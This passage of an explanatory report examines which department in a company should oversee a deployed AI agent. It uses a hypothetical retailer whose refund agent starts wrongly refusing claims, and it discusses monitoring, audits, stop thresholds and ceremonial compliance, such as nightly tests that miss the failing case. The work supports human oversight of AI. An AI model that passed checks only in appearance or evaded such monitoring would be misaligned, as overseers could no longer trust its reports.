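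Outside banking, many risk departments probably have no validators and mainly keep a register. They may also measure the wrong harm, counting what a problem costs the company rather than its customers. If the average refund is $40, the wrongful refusals initially save the retailer $40,000 a month, so such a department might rank them near the bottom. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, observed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that risk teams at large technology companies were mostly concerned with business risks, such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. Schuett suggested adding harm to society to their responsibilities.

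Periodic validation can miss an update, so a retailer that chose this placement would also need continuous monitoring and would probably depend on engineers for it.

### Engineering or product

The team that runs the refund agent can see its decisions, test it and switch it off without asking anyone. With help from customer service staff, who know the refund rules, the team could find and fix the error within a day, faster than any other department could.

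The team also has the most reason not to look. If the company judges it by the cost of handling refunds, the update will seem to have improved the agent. Klarna, a payments company, used AI heavily in customer service. Fortune (2025) reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had led to lower quality. This is one executive's explanation, and Klarna did notice the problem and decide to invest in human support. The product manager who told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended on releases described a similar incentive.

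IT departments may also have less access to AI systems than their position suggests. *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don’t fully control* (2026) describes an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives. Two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70% of respondents said the business was deploying technology faster than IT could track it. If the customer service department bought the refund agent directly from a vendor, the retailer's engineers might have no logs to read.

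A team like this can produce ceremonial compliance that looks very technical. It might run a thousand automated tests every night, and the agent might pass them all because none involves a broken item without a photograph. An outsider who saw the results would reasonably assume that someone was monitoring the agent's behavior.

### A dedicated AI safety unit

A company may find it easier to hire a few specialists than to train every department. Nearly 60% of respondents in McKinsey's survey named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI. At the retailer, a small unit could collect several hundred old requests, agree on the correct decision for each, and run them through the agent every night. If some of those requests involved damaged goods without photographs, the unit would probably see the change the morning after the update.

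Skill would not be enough if the unit had to persuade the refund team to act, as the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study had to persuade product teams. Schuett also objects that a separate team for AI risk could spread responsibility too thinly, and prefers to expand the existing risk team. Schuett gives no data for this judgment, and whether it holds may depend on whether that team has anyone who can test an AI system.

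### The chief AI officer

One way to give such a unit power is to put it under a chief AI officer. Fortune (2025) cites a survey of 3,739 senior IT decision-makers by Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services. Sixty percent of organizations already had a chief AI officer, and another 26% intended to appoint one in 2026. These officers frequently have to both promote AI and govern it.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guidebook favors this combination. It argues that existing positions, such as the chief information officer, may not be enough to both promote AI and control its risks. It recommends a chief AI officer who reports directly to the chief executive, knows where the company uses AI, and can suspend or block systems with a high impact on people's rights and safety. Such an officer would have the budget to repair the refund agent, and might be willing to stop it for a week to protect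 the reputation of the company's other AI systems.

The same officer would also choose which AI projects to fund, track their financial return and push the rest of the company to adopt them. This is a conflict of interest, though the guidebook does not call it one. An officer who promised the board large savings from the refund agent has a personal reason to consider a 0.5% error rate tolerable.

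The guidebook's safeguards help only partly. A company-wide steering committee must approve high-impact systems, but the chief AI officer chairs it. The officer must refer high-risk cases to a body such as a risk or ethics committee, which is a better check if its members don't work for the officer. However, the officer's own department decides which cases are high-risk, and it might not count refunds among them. The officer also reports major risks to the board at least once a year, but the refund agent could make 12,000 wrong decisions between reports.

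A company could keep the role and reduce the conflict by having the head of testing report to the risk chief or the board, and by letting that person publish error rates internally without the chief AI officer's approval. BSI concludes that good governance depends less on a title than on whether the responsible person or team has real power. No study reviewed here compares harm at companies whose chief AI officer has both duties with harm at companies that separate them, so the case for separation is an inference from the incentives and from what happened at banks.

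### Splitting the work among three teams

A split arrangement applies the three lines model to AI oversight. In Schuett's version for an AI company, product managers and research leads would form the first line, risk, legal and compliance staff the second, and internal audit the third. Legal staff belong in the second line if they only advise, but in the first if they are responsible for ensuring compliance. A deployer would have to adapt this, for example by putting the head of customer service in the first line.

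At the retailer, customer service staff could read 50 logs a week from each common type of request. The risk department would draw its own random sample of 600 logs every quarter, and could order the agent turned off if the refund manager refused to do it. Internal audit could then put some decisions it knew were wrong into the reviewers' queue, and record how many the reviewers caught and how long it took anyone to act. The auditors would need only a little knowledge of refunds to run this test, and the operating team could not pass it just by producing documents.

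Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that board directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The head of internal audit tells them how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks. Auditors can also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether people follow safety commitments only superficially. Schuett acknowledges that auditing slows work down, that executives may find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

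The auditors' access determines much of what they can discover. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list four kinds of information they might receive:

- policies and organization charts
- internal reports and system documentation
- interviews, incident records and results of internal tests
- the logs, model evaluations and monitoring systems themselves

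The auditors would find nothing wrong with the refund agent by reading policies and documentation. They might learn of the error from interviews and incident records if customers had complained or someone had already tested the right requests. They could find it themselves if they had the logs.

Gomez and colleagues also point out that audits of governance are cheaper than audits of a model's behavior and stay valid for longer. They were writing for companies that develop the most advanced AI, but a deployer's auditors would also be tempted to check that a committee met and leave the agent untested.

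In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75% of those familiar with the three lines model said their organization followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. There is slightly more evidence about audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of business units that had been audited perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. That survey was small, measured only perceptions, and did not involve AI.

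Schuett also quotes two critics on a well-known weakness of the model: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The second department may not realize that it sees only what the operating team chooses to show it. If the risk department chose its 600 logs from a file that customer service prepared, its check would not be independent.

Executives disagree about who is in charge of AI. Pearl Meyer, an executive pay consultancy, asked corporate leaders who is accountable for AI strategy (Fortune, 2026). Of those who responded, 32% named the top executives as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level below the top executives, and 17% the heads of departments such as legal and finance. The survey covered strategy rather than safety, but a company with this much disagreement could easily have three teams that each expect another to stop the refund agent.

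Letting all three teams stop it would create a different problem, as Minard and Mellendorf warn, because governance could then block everything. The retailer could avoid both problems by agreeing on a threshold in advance. For instance, the refund manager might have to switch off automatic refusals within four hours if more than 2% of the sampled damaged-goods decisions were wrong. If the manager did not, the risk chief would.

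### Small companies

A retailer with 30 employees can't divide oversight this way. It probably has no internal auditor, and one outside adviser may handle all its legal and privacy questions. BSI finds that smaller companies tend to use looser arrangements based on ability, while large companies and high-risk industries are moving faster toward formal ones. Relying on the most capable person makes good use of a small staff, but that person is often the one who set up the AI system and wants it to succeed.

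The work of checking an AI agent doesn't shrink in proportion to the company. If a small retailer's agent handles 2,000 requests a month and gets 0.5% wrong, it makes ten errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a reviewer would have to read a little over 500 randomly chosen logs, or about 26 hours of work. A faster method is to write 40 test requests that cover every rule in the refund policy and run them each morning. An employee could set this up once and then read only the answers that changed.

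Power is much less of a problem, because the owner can switch off the agent the same day. Independence is harder to arrange. Gomez and colleagues describe two options that a small company could borrow. It could combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists, or outsource the audit entirely. They note that outsiders can be more independent but that giving them access to sensitive information creates a security risk. A small retailer could limit that risk by paying a reviewer to pose as a customer every few months, with no access to its records. The reviewer should report to the owner, not to the employee who runs the agent.
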